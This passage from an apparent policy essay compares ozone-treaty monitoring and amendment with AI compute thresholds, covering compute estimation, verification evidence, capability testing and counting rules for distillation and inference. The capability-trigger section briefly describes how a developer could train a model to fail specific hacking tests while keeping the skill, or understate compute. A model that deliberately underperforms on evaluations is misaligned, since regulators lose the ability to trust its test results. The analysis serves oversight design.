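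Progress has been slow. In 2024 the members set aside $400,000 to evaluate possible sites. In 2025 they added $100,000 to evaluate further and prepare with countries that had volunteered, and asked the treaty's fund for developing countries to consider paying for pilot projects. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) records that the subject came up again that month.

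In November 2026, the members failed to reach a decision on new stations. They acknowledged that the gaps mattered, especially in the Global South, but could not settle issues such as the operating arrangements for host countries. They also discussed who would govern and finance the stations, how to share the data and who would be liable. Money was probably not the only obstacle, since the members agreed at the same meeting on $695 million for the treaty's fund for 2027 to 2029. A country might also hesitate to host a station because it could produce evidence against the country's own factories or a neighbour's.

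The existing network is under strain too. In September 2026, the World Meteorological Organization warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). As long as the remote stations keep running, a large new source anywhere would eventually show up in the global total. But if the source were in a region without nearby stations, scientists could not tell the other members which country to ask about it.

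## Checking reported training compute

If an AI developer reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 2 × 10²⁵, no monitoring station will detect the difference. A regulator can ask for the figures behind the total, check whether they are consistent, and compare them with other evidence, such as a cloud company's bills, electricity use, chip sales or what the model can do.

### Two routes to the same total

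Anyone who knows enough about a training run can estimate its compute from either the model or the hardware. The model-based estimate uses the 6 × N × D formula. The hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips achieve).

Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and utilisation is 40 per cent. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is

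20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the model uses 400 billion parameters per token and trained on 26 trillion tokens, the 6 × N × D formula gives the same answer:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Outsiders rarely know all of these numbers. Few developers publish their utilisation, and one Epoch AI analysis had estimates of it for only 22 models. Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language model training at 20 to 60 per cent, while Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, gives 30 to 50 per cent for large runs.

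The number format matters because chips typically work twice as fast when each number uses half as many bits. The table shows how the estimate for this run changes when an outsider has to guess.

| Unknown | Plausible values | Estimated total, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 20 to 60 per cent | 3.1 × 10²⁵ to 9.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Number format | 16-bit or 8-bit | 6.2 × 10²⁵ or 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Training time | 60 to 120 days | 4.1 × 10²⁵ to 8.3 × 10²⁵ |
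| All three | As above | 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Training tokens, using 6 × N × D | 15 to 40 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ to 9.6 × 10²⁵ |

Every total in the table is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. An outsider who was sure of the chip count could therefore tell that the EU's rules applied, but not whether the model had crossed California's threshold of 10²⁶.

The 6 × N × D formula is easy to misapply. A mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters might use only 100 billion on each token, so someone who used 2 trillion for N would overestimate the training compute twentyfold. If the developer trained on the same data twice, someone who used the size of the dataset for D would get half the true total.

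### How well the estimates agree

Simple arithmetic gives a good estimate of training compute when a developer publishes enough detail. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a fuller calculation that allows for long texts, a difference of about 6 per cent. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would have needed about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which fits the two to four months that large runs usually take.

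Erben and colleagues also compared the two methods on models whose developers had disclosed the necessary details, and found that the totals were comparable. Earlier research that used guesses for some of the inputs found that the two methods' totals differed by a factor of 2 at most. Neither comparison checked the estimates against an audited total. No one appears to have systematically tested outsiders' estimates against totals that secretive companies later disclosed.

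Epoch AI's own error margins are the best available guide to the accuracy of its estimates. It aims for ranges that contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. The range is a factor of 3 either way if the important details are known, 10 if some are ambiguous and 31 if the estimate rests almost entirely on guesses about unreported details. GPT-4 is in the last group because its estimate depends on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. With a margin of 31, the range for an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP runs from 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶, which is too wide to show whether a model exceeds either threshold.

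A regulator can demand the missing details. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance, which is too lenient near a threshold. A developer could report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP based on its token count while its hardware records implied 7 × 10²⁵, and the gap would still be under tenfold. Since the two methods rarely give estimates that differ by more than a factor of 2, a regulator could reasonably start asking questions when the estimates differ by a factor of 3.

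Agreement between the two methods does not prove that a report is honest, either. If the developer in the example halved both the token count and the training days it reported, both methods would give 3.1 × 10²⁵. According to the study, comparing a developer's own figures cannot expose this kind of fraud, and direct verification would require access to the hardware.

### Evidence the developer does not write

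Other records could expose figures that are consistent but false. The table shows what each kind can reveal.

| Evidence | Total computation | Division between training and inference |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | An upper limit for each customer | Often |
| Electricity use | A rough figure for a site | No |
| Chip sales and data-centre power | Capacity, not use | No |
| Company accounts | Spending, not operations | Roughly |
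| Staff disclosures | Possibly, for a single model | Possibly |
| Outside evaluators | Possibly, if they see the logs | Yes, if they see how compute is allocated |

Cloud companies keep detailed billing records of the chips they rent out. A customer that used tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for weeks probably trained a large model. Multiplying the number of chips by the time used and an assumed utilisation gives an upper limit on the size of the run. But about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments to cooperate. The records are also less independent when the cloud company and the developer are closely tied, as at Google.

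Large developers use several suppliers. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic rents compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and uses its own software to assign work to four kinds of chip. A regulator would have to combine all four suppliers' records to check the company's total. Anthropic is also starting to lease data centres that partners will run for it, so companies that are not traditional cloud suppliers will hold some of the records.

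**Electricity.** An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts. To estimate a site's power, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads. If the 20,000 chips in the example were H100s, they would draw about 27.5 megawatts and use 59 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document a model's energy consumption, so a regulator could work backwards from 59 gigawatt-hours to 1.8 million chip-days and compare that with the reported hardware. However, chips also use electricity when they answer customers' questions, and meter readings don't separate that use from training.

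**Chips and data centres.** Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* describes a database of chip sales that the institute builds from financial reports and company disclosures. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together they have the computing capacity of 2 million H100s. The run in the example would need only 1 per cent of that capacity, so sales figures are far too coarse to reveal it.

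Data-centre power gives a better idea of how much computing hardware one company has. Epoch AI used OpenAI's disclosure of its total power capacity to estimate that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. At the same utilisation, that many chips could complete the 90-day run in about 25 hours, so knowing the company's capacity barely helps in estimating the size of any one model.

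The estimates are less certain for companies with many other uses for their chips. Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2025 ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among the lab, cloud customers and other AI products. Inference can also be hard to assign to one company. For example, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* considers tracking this computation as a separate category.

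Company accounts are the best public evidence of how AI companies divide their computing among different uses. Anthropic reported in its prospectus a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development, and estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. Such figures are still rare. Epoch AI found enough data to break down spending at only three notable AI companies, and its figures for Anthropic came from press reports.

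It is harder to work out one model's training compute from this spending. If $5 billion went to research and development, and chips cost $1.50 to $3 an hour and ran at 40 per cent of an H100's peak, the money would buy roughly 2.4 × 10²⁷ to 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is enough for 24 to 47 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, yet most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. Research spending also pays for failed experiments and evaluations, which the EU does not count. The EU does count the inference that reinforcement learning requires, which comes out of the same spending.

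**People inside the company.** An engineer with access to the training logs could reveal a model's total training compute, how much of it went to reinforcement learning, and whether the company had left anything out of its report. Erben and colleagues recommend secure, anonymous channels for such disclosures. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but a regulator cannot count on anyone coming forward.

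Outside evaluators can check more regularly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publicly measure three things, including how it allocates compute. It says independent evaluators will monitor such measures, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. In October 2026 the company gave six staff members of the evaluation group METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*.

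This could be the most informative evidence, but a company-wide breakdown is not enough to verify a model's total. The evaluators would need to trace the logs of every run that contributed to the model. They are also there at the company's invitation, and a developer that wanted to hide a model would be less likely to invite them.

### Working backwards from capability

A regulator can also test the model and estimate how much compute its performance would normally require. This is more like measuring the ozone layer than measuring CFCs. It measures the effect the law is meant to address, but that effect can have other causes.

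Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores when a company reveals little about its hardware or data. It collects scores on many benchmarks from models with known training compute and fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute for each benchmark. For a model with unknown compute, it finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and combines the results. It then checks whether the estimate remains reasonable when some scores are left out. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could use a similar method to spot-check models supposedly well below the threshold.

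The precision of a compute estimate depends on how steeply test scores rise with compute. If scores rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and a model's score is uncertain by 3 points, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2. Near the top of the test, a tenfold increase might add only 2 points, and the same 3-point uncertainty would make the estimate uncertain by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32. A regulator therefore needs tests on which the best models still score well below the maximum.

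The curves also depend on the reported totals of other models. If several developers had understated their compute by the same factor, another developer that did the same would look normal.

A model that performs as if it had ten times its declared compute deserves an inquiry, but the explanation may be innocent. The model may have learned from a larger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind. The model may also reason for longer than the models used to fit the curve, or use tools such as web search. Its developer may also have found a more efficient way to train.

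The regulator could test some of these explanations by repeating the benchmarks without tools and with a fixed limit on answer length. If the model's lead disappears, inference or tools probably explain it. If the lead remains, the regulator could ask which models supplied training data, and then examine the training logs. The benchmarks alone cannot distinguish a secret improvement in algorithms from a false report.

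This check works only on models that the regulator can use. If a company trains a model and keeps it for internal research, outsiders cannot test it.

### How quickly the expected relationship changes

Better algorithms steadily make old curves misleading. If efficiency doubles every nine months, the rate that *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites, a curve fitted to models from late 2024 will overestimate the compute of a model released two years later by a factor of

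2^(24/9) ≈ 6.3

An honest developer that declared 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would appear to have used 10²⁶. Epoch AI reduces this problem by comparing models with others of similar efficiency. For leading language models from 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. But it is hard to judge which models are similarly efficient when a company keeps its methods secret.

The nine-month figure may also be out of date, because faster algorithmic progress could explain part of the acceleration that METR sees in OpenAI's pretraining. If the doubling time were now four and a half months, the error after two years would be a factor of 40.

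| Time since the curve was fitted | Overestimate if efficiency doubles every 9 months | Overestimate if it doubles every 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 1 year | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 2 years | 6.3 times | 40 times |

Progress is also uneven. Moonshot said its new training method for Kimi K3 doubled what it got from each token. If so, that was nine months of average progress in one model. Erben and colleagues note that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly and that measuring algorithmic efficiency at the scale of the largest models is prohibitively expensive. A regulator would have to refit its curves at least every few months, and even then a twofold discrepancy would be weak evidence of misreporting.

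### No shared atmosphere

The main difference from the ozone record is that chemical emissions mix into one atmosphere that anyone can sample, while computation leaves no such shared trace. Without asking any factory for its records, scientists worked out that the world emits about 14,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year. A data centre turns its electricity into heat, and the heat is the same whether the chips trained a model or answered customers' questions. A model's finished parameters may be public, but nobody can tell from them how many operations the training took.

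Adding up the world's chips gives an upper limit on total computation, but that limit is far too high to reveal an unreported training run. The developer or its suppliers hold nearly all the more precise evidence, so a regulator needs either a legal right to see it or a company willing to share it.

With good access to training logs, an AI regulator could connect each run to a particular company and model, whereas an air sample cannot identify the factory that released a gas. But the evidence in the air lasts much longer. In 2018, scientists could still measure CFC-11 that factories had released years earlier. A regulator that becomes suspicious of a model two years after its training can reconstruct the total compute only if someone has kept the logs.

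## Correcting a counting rule after a leak is found

The Montreal Protocol's members can fix a gap in its limits in two ways. They can tighten the limit on a listed chemical, and the change binds every country within months. Listing a new chemical or rewriting a definition takes longer and binds only the countries that ratify the change.

### Adjustments and amendments

Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) calls the quicker procedure an adjustment. It can change the size and timing of a limit, or the ODP that the treaty assigns to a chemical:

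1. The Ozone Secretariat sends the proposal to all members at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The members try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of the countries voting can adopt it, as long as these include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones.
3. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after the members receive formal notice, even in countries that voted against it.

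The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026) lists the next annual meeting tentatively for 25–29 October 2027. A proposal sent out by 25 April that year could therefore bind every member by about May 2028.

The voting rule in the 1987 text favoured large users of the chemicals, because the two-thirds also had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption. The London amendment, reproduced by the Ozone Secretariat, replaced that condition with the two majorities. In practice the members work by consensus. In July 2026 a dispute over committee membership threatened to force the first vote under the treaty, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026). The members settled it without one. As long as they avoid voting, a few determined countries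 can delay an adjustment that the rules would let a majority pass.

Adding a chemical to the treaty takes an amendment, which comes into force only after a set number of countries ratify it and binds only the countries that do. The London amendment, which listed methyl chloroform, took about two years to come into force. The Kigali amendment on HFCs was adopted in October 2016 and took effect in January 2019. By 2026, 176 of the 198 members had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The other 22 have no HFC limit under the treaty.

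Any member may also go further than the treaty requires. But if one country restricted its own use of feedstock, chemical companies could move the work to another.

### What the expert panels can start

Three standing panels advise the members on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. They produce a full assessment every four years and shorter reports in between. The technology panel and its committees rely on more than 150 volunteers. Under Article 2, the members must base adjustments and new listings on these assessments, so a dispute over what the panels should study can delay a correction long before anyone proposes a limit.

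When the panels report a problem, only governments can propose a remedy. In July 2026, Lesotho proposed that the members request information about nitrous oxide, a gas released largely by fertilised soil. Lesotho argued that it was the last ozone-depleting substance outside the treaty, although dichloromethane is outside it too. Lesotho later withdrew the proposal and said it might try again.

### The feedstock talks since 2023

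The members adopted a decision on methyl bromide feedstock in 2023 and a broader one on reducing feedstock emissions in 2024. Neither limited feedstock use. The draft they negotiated in Nairobi in November 2025 was mainly a request for information and would not have limited feedstock use either. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) describes how the talks failed over four days.

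On the first day, some delegations objected to the work of collecting more data. One asked what the proposal was for, since the treaty does not count feedstock as production. The proposal's sponsors replied that countries would supply the information voluntarily and that emissions seemed much higher than anyone had assumed. Other delegations then disputed that feedstock caused the higher emissions, or argued that some of the data belonged under the UN climate convention.

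By the third day the group had provisionally agreed to ask the technology panel for an update in its 2027 report. In return, the sponsors gave up the paragraphs inviting countries to supply emissions data for individual processes. The group could not agree to ask for scenarios of how feedstock emissions might affect the ozone layer, or for data about halon-1301, which manufacturers use to make the insecticide fipronil. The sponsors offered to refer to feedstocks with "exceptionally high emissions factors" instead of naming halon-1301, but the group still did not agree.

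The EU and Switzerland had put forward a feedstock proposal that July. The bulletin doesn't name the countries that spoke in the negotiating group, so the public record doesn't show who blocked the proposal. In the same week, delegates removed a reference to eastern China from a decision on HFC-23, an example of how detail can be lost when decisions require consensus.

Feedstock then disappeared from the formal agenda. At the July 2026 working group, the technology panel's chemicals committee reminded members that the treaty's controls do not apply to feedstock, and explained that the recent growth in emissions came mainly from demand for two raw materials for plastics, tetrafluoroethylene and hexafluoropropylene. The provisional agenda for the November meeting in Kigali had no item on feedstock, and none of the government proposals in the Ozone Secretariat's *Draft decisions for consideration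 by the Thirty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties* (2026) addressed it.

The members adopted 22 decisions in Kigali. The Ozone Secretariat's summary does not list them all, but it mentions none on feedstock. The members could have raised feedstock under "other matters", but an adjustment needs six months' notice and no adjustment was on the agenda, so the deduction still applies.

### Could an adjustment narrow the deduction?

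Andersen and colleagues argued in 2021 that the members could restrict the feedstock exemption by adjustment, which would spare them years of ratification. Article 2 gives this some support because it lets an adjustment change the "scope, amount and timing" of reductions in production or consumption.

An adjustment that reduces production would seem to leave feedstock untouched, because Article 1 already subtracts feedstock in its definition of "production". Past practice also suggests that changing the definition takes an amendment. The members added the present deduction to Article 1 by amendment in 1990. They used another amendment to change the definition of a controlled substance in 2016, as the UK Government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) shows. If narrowing the deduction also takes an amendment, a country with a large feedstock industry could decline to ratify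 it.

The members might avoid both procedures by using an ordinary decision to put a figure, say 0.5 per cent, on the "insignificant" losses they left undefined in 1992. A country that used 10,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride and lost 430 would then exceed its 50-tonne allowance by 380 tonnes, or 418 ODP-weighted tonnes. A country that disliked the result could argue that the members had changed the treaty while claiming to interpret it, though they introduced the exclusion itself in 1989 as a clarification, without an amendment.

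The 2025 talks never reached this question, because the members could not agree even to collect the data.

### Why the solvent was easier to control

The table compares four gaps in the treaty. The HFC gap concerns climate, not ozone.

| Gap | Repair | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride not listed in 1987 | Amendment in June 1990, after 33 months | Phased out worldwide, apart from exempt uses |
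| HCFCs not listed in 1987 | Amendment in November 1992, after five years | Developing countries still phasing them out |
| HFCs not listed | Amendment in October 2016 | 22 members not bound |
| Feedstock losses, excluded since 1989 | None | Voluntary measures only |

Companies stood to lose money in every case, so industry opposition alone cannot explain the difference. Dow fought the controls on methyl chloroform and lost. But most of its customers could clean metal some other way, while a company that makes plastic from HCFC-22 would need a new process or a different product. Some feedstock also goes into coolants that governments want as replacements for HFCs, so even those with no chemical industry to protect have reason to hesitate.

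The harm was also easier to see in 1990, when the ozone hole was growing and solvent evaporating from an open tank clearly reached the air. Scientists can detect feedstock losses only by comparing emissions with reported production, and these losses delay the ozone layer's recovery, which is already under way.

The 1990 repair may even have strengthened the feedstock exemption, because the amendment that listed methyl chloroform also wrote the deduction into the treaty.

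Money is also an obstacle, because a developing country has little reason to accept a feedstock limit without knowing who will pay for it. The treaty's fund helps developing countries pay for new controls, and the technology panel estimated that meeting existing commitments would require $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion in 2027–2029. The members agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it carried over from earlier years. Several donors considered the panel's estimates too high, and the United States said that the previous round of funding had far exceeded needs.

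### Who can change an AI threshold

The EU's AI Act separates the number from the definition much as the treaty does. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the 10²⁵ threshold when technology makes this necessary, and to add benchmarks and other indicators. The Commission makes these changes by delegated act, which changes details of a law without the full legislative process. The European Parliament or the member countries' governments can block a delegated act within three months, which they can extend to six. If neither objects, it applies throughout the EU.

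The Commission can use the same procedure to revise the criteria for designating a model below the threshold. The criteria include the model's parameters, data, test results and number of users. A panel of independent experts can also alert the Commission to a model it should consider. This panel is similar to the ozone treaty's panels, with the advantage that the Commission can act on a warning without the agreement of 198 countries.

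It is less clear whether a delegated act could change what the threshold counts. The Act refers to computation used for "training", and EU law allows delegated acts to change only non-essential parts of a law. Adding the inference that a model performs for customers would probably need new legislation. But the Commission can rewrite its guidelines at any time, and those already settle most practical questions, such as whether to count reward models. Like the members' 1992 decision on insignificant losses, a new interpretation can change what is counted without amending the text.

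| Rule | Who can change the number | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless the Parliament or governments object | Still 10²⁵ in the text of July 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The government, by amending its decree | In force only since January 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |
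| Executive Order 14110 | The Commerce Department | None before the order's revocation |

The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold since July.

California's Department of Technology must consider each year whether the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer still fit the technology. Among other things, it must weigh whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The department can only recommend changes, so changing the threshold still takes a bill signed by the governor. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the threshold by regulation. New York's threshold, like California's, is set by statute.

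A threshold that officials can change easily is also easier to weaken. The 2023 executive order was the most flexible of these rules because it required the Commerce Department to keep the technical conditions up to date, but a new president was able to end it by signing an order.

AI rules need to be corrected faster than the ozone treaty was. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every nine months, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 13 in the 33 months it took to list methyl chloroform. Even in a six-month objection period, it would fall by a factor of 1.6.

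Regulators also have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. To keep covering models of the same capability, the EU would have to lower its threshold from 10²⁵ to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP after three years. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10²⁶ instead, so that it covers only the most advanced models. Either position is reasonable, depending on whether the threshold is meant to measure danger or to identify the leading models. The ozone treaty's members rarely face this choice, since a tonne of CFC-11 does no more damage now than it did in 1987.

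### Triggers based on the developer

A law could avoid much of this maintenance by regulating companies according to their size or spending. Suppose it covered any developer that spent more than $1 billion a year on computing for AI. Anthropic, whose compute bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, would pass that threshold in about three weeks. As with a yearly compute total, nobody would have to decide which runs belonged to which model. Auditors already check company accounts. The law would also cover models that a company kept for its own use.

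Such a rule would also have covered the Claude models of 2026 that fell below California's threshold.

A limit based on a company's spending is a poor guide to how dangerous any particular model is. A bank with a large budget for customer service might exceed the limit without training anything dangerous, while a small company could fine-tune an open model for a few thousand dollars and stay far below it.

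Developers could also arrange their accounts to stay below a spending threshold. Even if the law added up the spending of firms under common control, two firms with different owners might share a model. A cloud company could supply chips in exchange for shares, so the developer would spend little cash. Counting all computing at market prices would close that loophole. If the rule counted only research, a developer could record part of its reinforcement learning as a cost of serving customers. Revenue is even easier to keep low, because a laboratory with wealthy investors can train large models for years before it sells anything.

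### Triggers based on tested capability

Testing models comes closer to measuring the harm the law is meant to prevent than counting training compute does. It would catch a small distilled model with one dangerous skill and exempt a large model that turned out to be harmless. It would need no correction for better algorithms, although the tests would go out of date as models reached the top scores or trained on leaked questions.

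The result depends on how hard the tester tries. Suppose a law covers any model that completes 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time on each task. With one attempt per task it falls well short. With ten independent attempts, it completes

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent

and crosses the line. A developer could stay outside the law by reporting only first attempts, giving the model no tools or writing poor instructions. It could also train the model to fail those particular tasks, while leaving an ability that a user could restore with a little fine-tuning. Independent testers who choose the conditions themselves would make this harder, but they would need access to the model and time to work with it.

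Tests also come late. By then the developer has paid for the training and may already be using the model internally, and a thief could have copied it.

### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms because they propose the threshold only as a cheap first filter, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* does. Testing every model would be very expensive. At the prices used earlier, running a thousand tasks at 10¹⁸ FLOP each costs $4,000 to $8,000 per model. Testing the 80,000 modified versions of Llama listed at the end of 2024 would have cost $320 million to $640 million, mostly spent on models that nobody had reason to fear.

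Compute is defensible as one trigger for testing, but not as the only one. A dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold is not sent for testing, and the threshold will miss more of these models over time because better algorithms and distillation reduce the compute they need. A company-wide trigger could catch some of them, and a power to designate individual models could catch others.

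How a law combines its thresholds matters as much as which thresholds it uses. SB 1047 and New York's 2025 bill covered only models that exceeded both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, so a developer could escape by staying under either one. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. If a law applied when a developer crossed any one of its thresholds, the developer would have to stay under all of them to avoid it. Such a law would also cover a bank with a large customer-service budget, so the first duty it imposed would have to be light, such as a short report on what the company had trained.

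## One model counted under five rules

A hypothetical developer trains a language model with 50 billion parameters, partly on synthetic text. The developer generates that text by running another company's open model, the teacher, on its own chips, and keeps the text private. The token counts below fit the formulas from earlier sections.

| Activity | Tokens | Compute, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ |
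| Continued training on newer data | 10 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating the synthetic data, with 250 billion active parameters | 2 trillion | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the teacher | About 67 trillion | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| Inference for users in the first year | 200 trillion | 2 × 10²⁵ |

The total depends on which of these activities a law includes.

| What the rule counts | Total, in FLOP | Over the EU's 10²⁵? | Over California's 10²⁶? |
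|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| All training of the model's parameters | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| All training and synthetic data | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| All training, synthetic data and the teacher's training | 1.13 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| All training, synthetic data and inference, without the teacher | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

The largest total is almost 19 times the smallest, for the same model. Under the EU's guidelines, the total would be 1.3 × 10²⁵. Under California's law, it would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, or slightly more if a court decided that synthetic data counted. No current law counts the teacher's training or the inference for users.

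Even a count of 1.3 × 10²⁵ does not put the model clearly over the EU threshold. The European Commission allows a 30 per cent margin, so a provider could honestly report 1.0 × 10²⁵, which is at the threshold but not over it. If the data were public and did not count, the provider could report 9.3 × 10²⁴.

The model might also be missing from public lists of models over 10²⁵. Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately from a model's main training total and relies partly on how developers describe each stage. If this developer called everything after pretraining "fine-tuning", the main total would be 6 × 10²⁴.

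### What each rule would catch, require and encourage

**Pretraining only.** This rule does not cover the invented model, but it covers an older one that took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain and had almost no further training, even if the older model is much weaker. The rule made more sense when pretraining accounted for nearly all training compute, but it accounts for only half of the invented model's.

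A regulator would need the number of pretraining tokens and a record of when pretraining ended. The end date is hard to verify because continued training can use exactly the same method, so a developer could declare pretraining finished early and do the rest under another name. Chip records don't solve this problem either. Erben and colleagues note that these records cannot separate the work of two processes sharing a chip, so a developer might need separate hardware for the computation that counts.

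A rule that counts **all training of the parameters** covers the model, along with some that crossed the threshold through small updates. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, warns that developers might avoid minor safety changes to stay under the threshold. A model at 9.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cross it after 10²³ FLOP of safety training. This is a real problem, but only for models already very close to the threshold.

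The regulator would need token counts for every stage, including reinforcement learning attempts the developer discarded. To check them, it would also need the number and type of chips, their running time and their utilisation. Erben and colleagues suggest accepting averages, since a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every half hour and logs for each chip would be unwieldy.

The developer's best response would be to replace reinforcement learning with distillation. In Alibaba's experiment, distillation took about a tenth as many chip hours and gave a better result. If the number of operations fell in the same proportion, the total would drop to 9.3 × 10²⁴, below the EU threshold, and the model might be at least as capable.

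**Training and synthetic data.** Adding the compute used to generate the synthetic data raises the total by only 8 per cent. The rule would also catch models whose developers generated huge amounts of text and threw most of it away. If this developer had generated 20 trillion tokens to get its 2 trillion, generating them would alone have taken 10²⁵ FLOP.

The regulator would need the number of tokens generated and the teacher's operations per token. The industry submission says that isolating the computation behind the synthetic part of a dataset is technically infeasible. That objection is weaker if discarded text also counts, because the developer can report all the text the teacher generated for the project without tracing which of it was used. The objection is much stronger for text bought from a supplier or generated by a closed model.

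EU providers already have to publish part of this record. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), the template for their training-data summaries includes the names of any models on the market that generated synthetic data, and information about other models used, including the provider's own. Adding the number of tokens would take little more work.

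The developer could lower the total by publishing the data, because the EU guidelines don't count the compute used to generate published data, or by using a smaller teacher. A teacher with 25 billion active parameters would cut the compute for generating the data to 10²³ FLOP. Buying a finished dataset could also lower the total if nobody asked how the seller made it. Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate reusable data. They argue that a counting method should treat bought and home-made data the same, since developers use compute to train on either.

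**The teacher's training as well.** Only this rule puts the model over California's threshold. It would do the same to almost any student of the same teacher, however small. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations with models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, which made regulating students seem manageable. But they acknowledged that distillation is cheap enough for the number to grow quickly, and gave the example of Orca, a model that six people developed using answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

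The regulator would need the teacher's training total, which the teacher's owner may keep secret. With an outside estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 3, the student's total could be anywhere from 4.6 × 10²⁵ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, a range that includes California's threshold. If the teacher had learned from an earlier model, the regulator would also need that model's total and the totals of any models before it.

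The rule would encourage the developer to hide its teacher model or choose one just small enough to keep the student's total under the limit. With a teacher trained on 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that total would be 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Pistillo and Villalobos's alternative is a threshold ten times lower for distilled models. It gives the same results here without the teacher's total, because the model's own training exceeds both lowered thresholds, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. But the training of many ordinary models that used a little synthetic data would exceed them too.

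**Training, synthetic data and inference.** This rule would cover popular models even if they were not especially capable. A weaker model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train would cross the EU threshold after three months of the same inference. If the count never reset, the invented model would cross California's threshold in its fifth year without having changed.

The regulator would need usage records from every company that ran the model. If the developer published the parameters, the regulator might be unable to get records for much of the inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes inference increasingly moving to local hardware, which would make the records less complete even if nobody tried to evade the rule. Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues, who give the most detailed defence of the EU threshold, also leave enforcement on inference unresolved.

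### Showing that nothing is missing

Under all five rules, the developer could leave out a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the regimes it reviews, including the EU's, has an independent technical way to check that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

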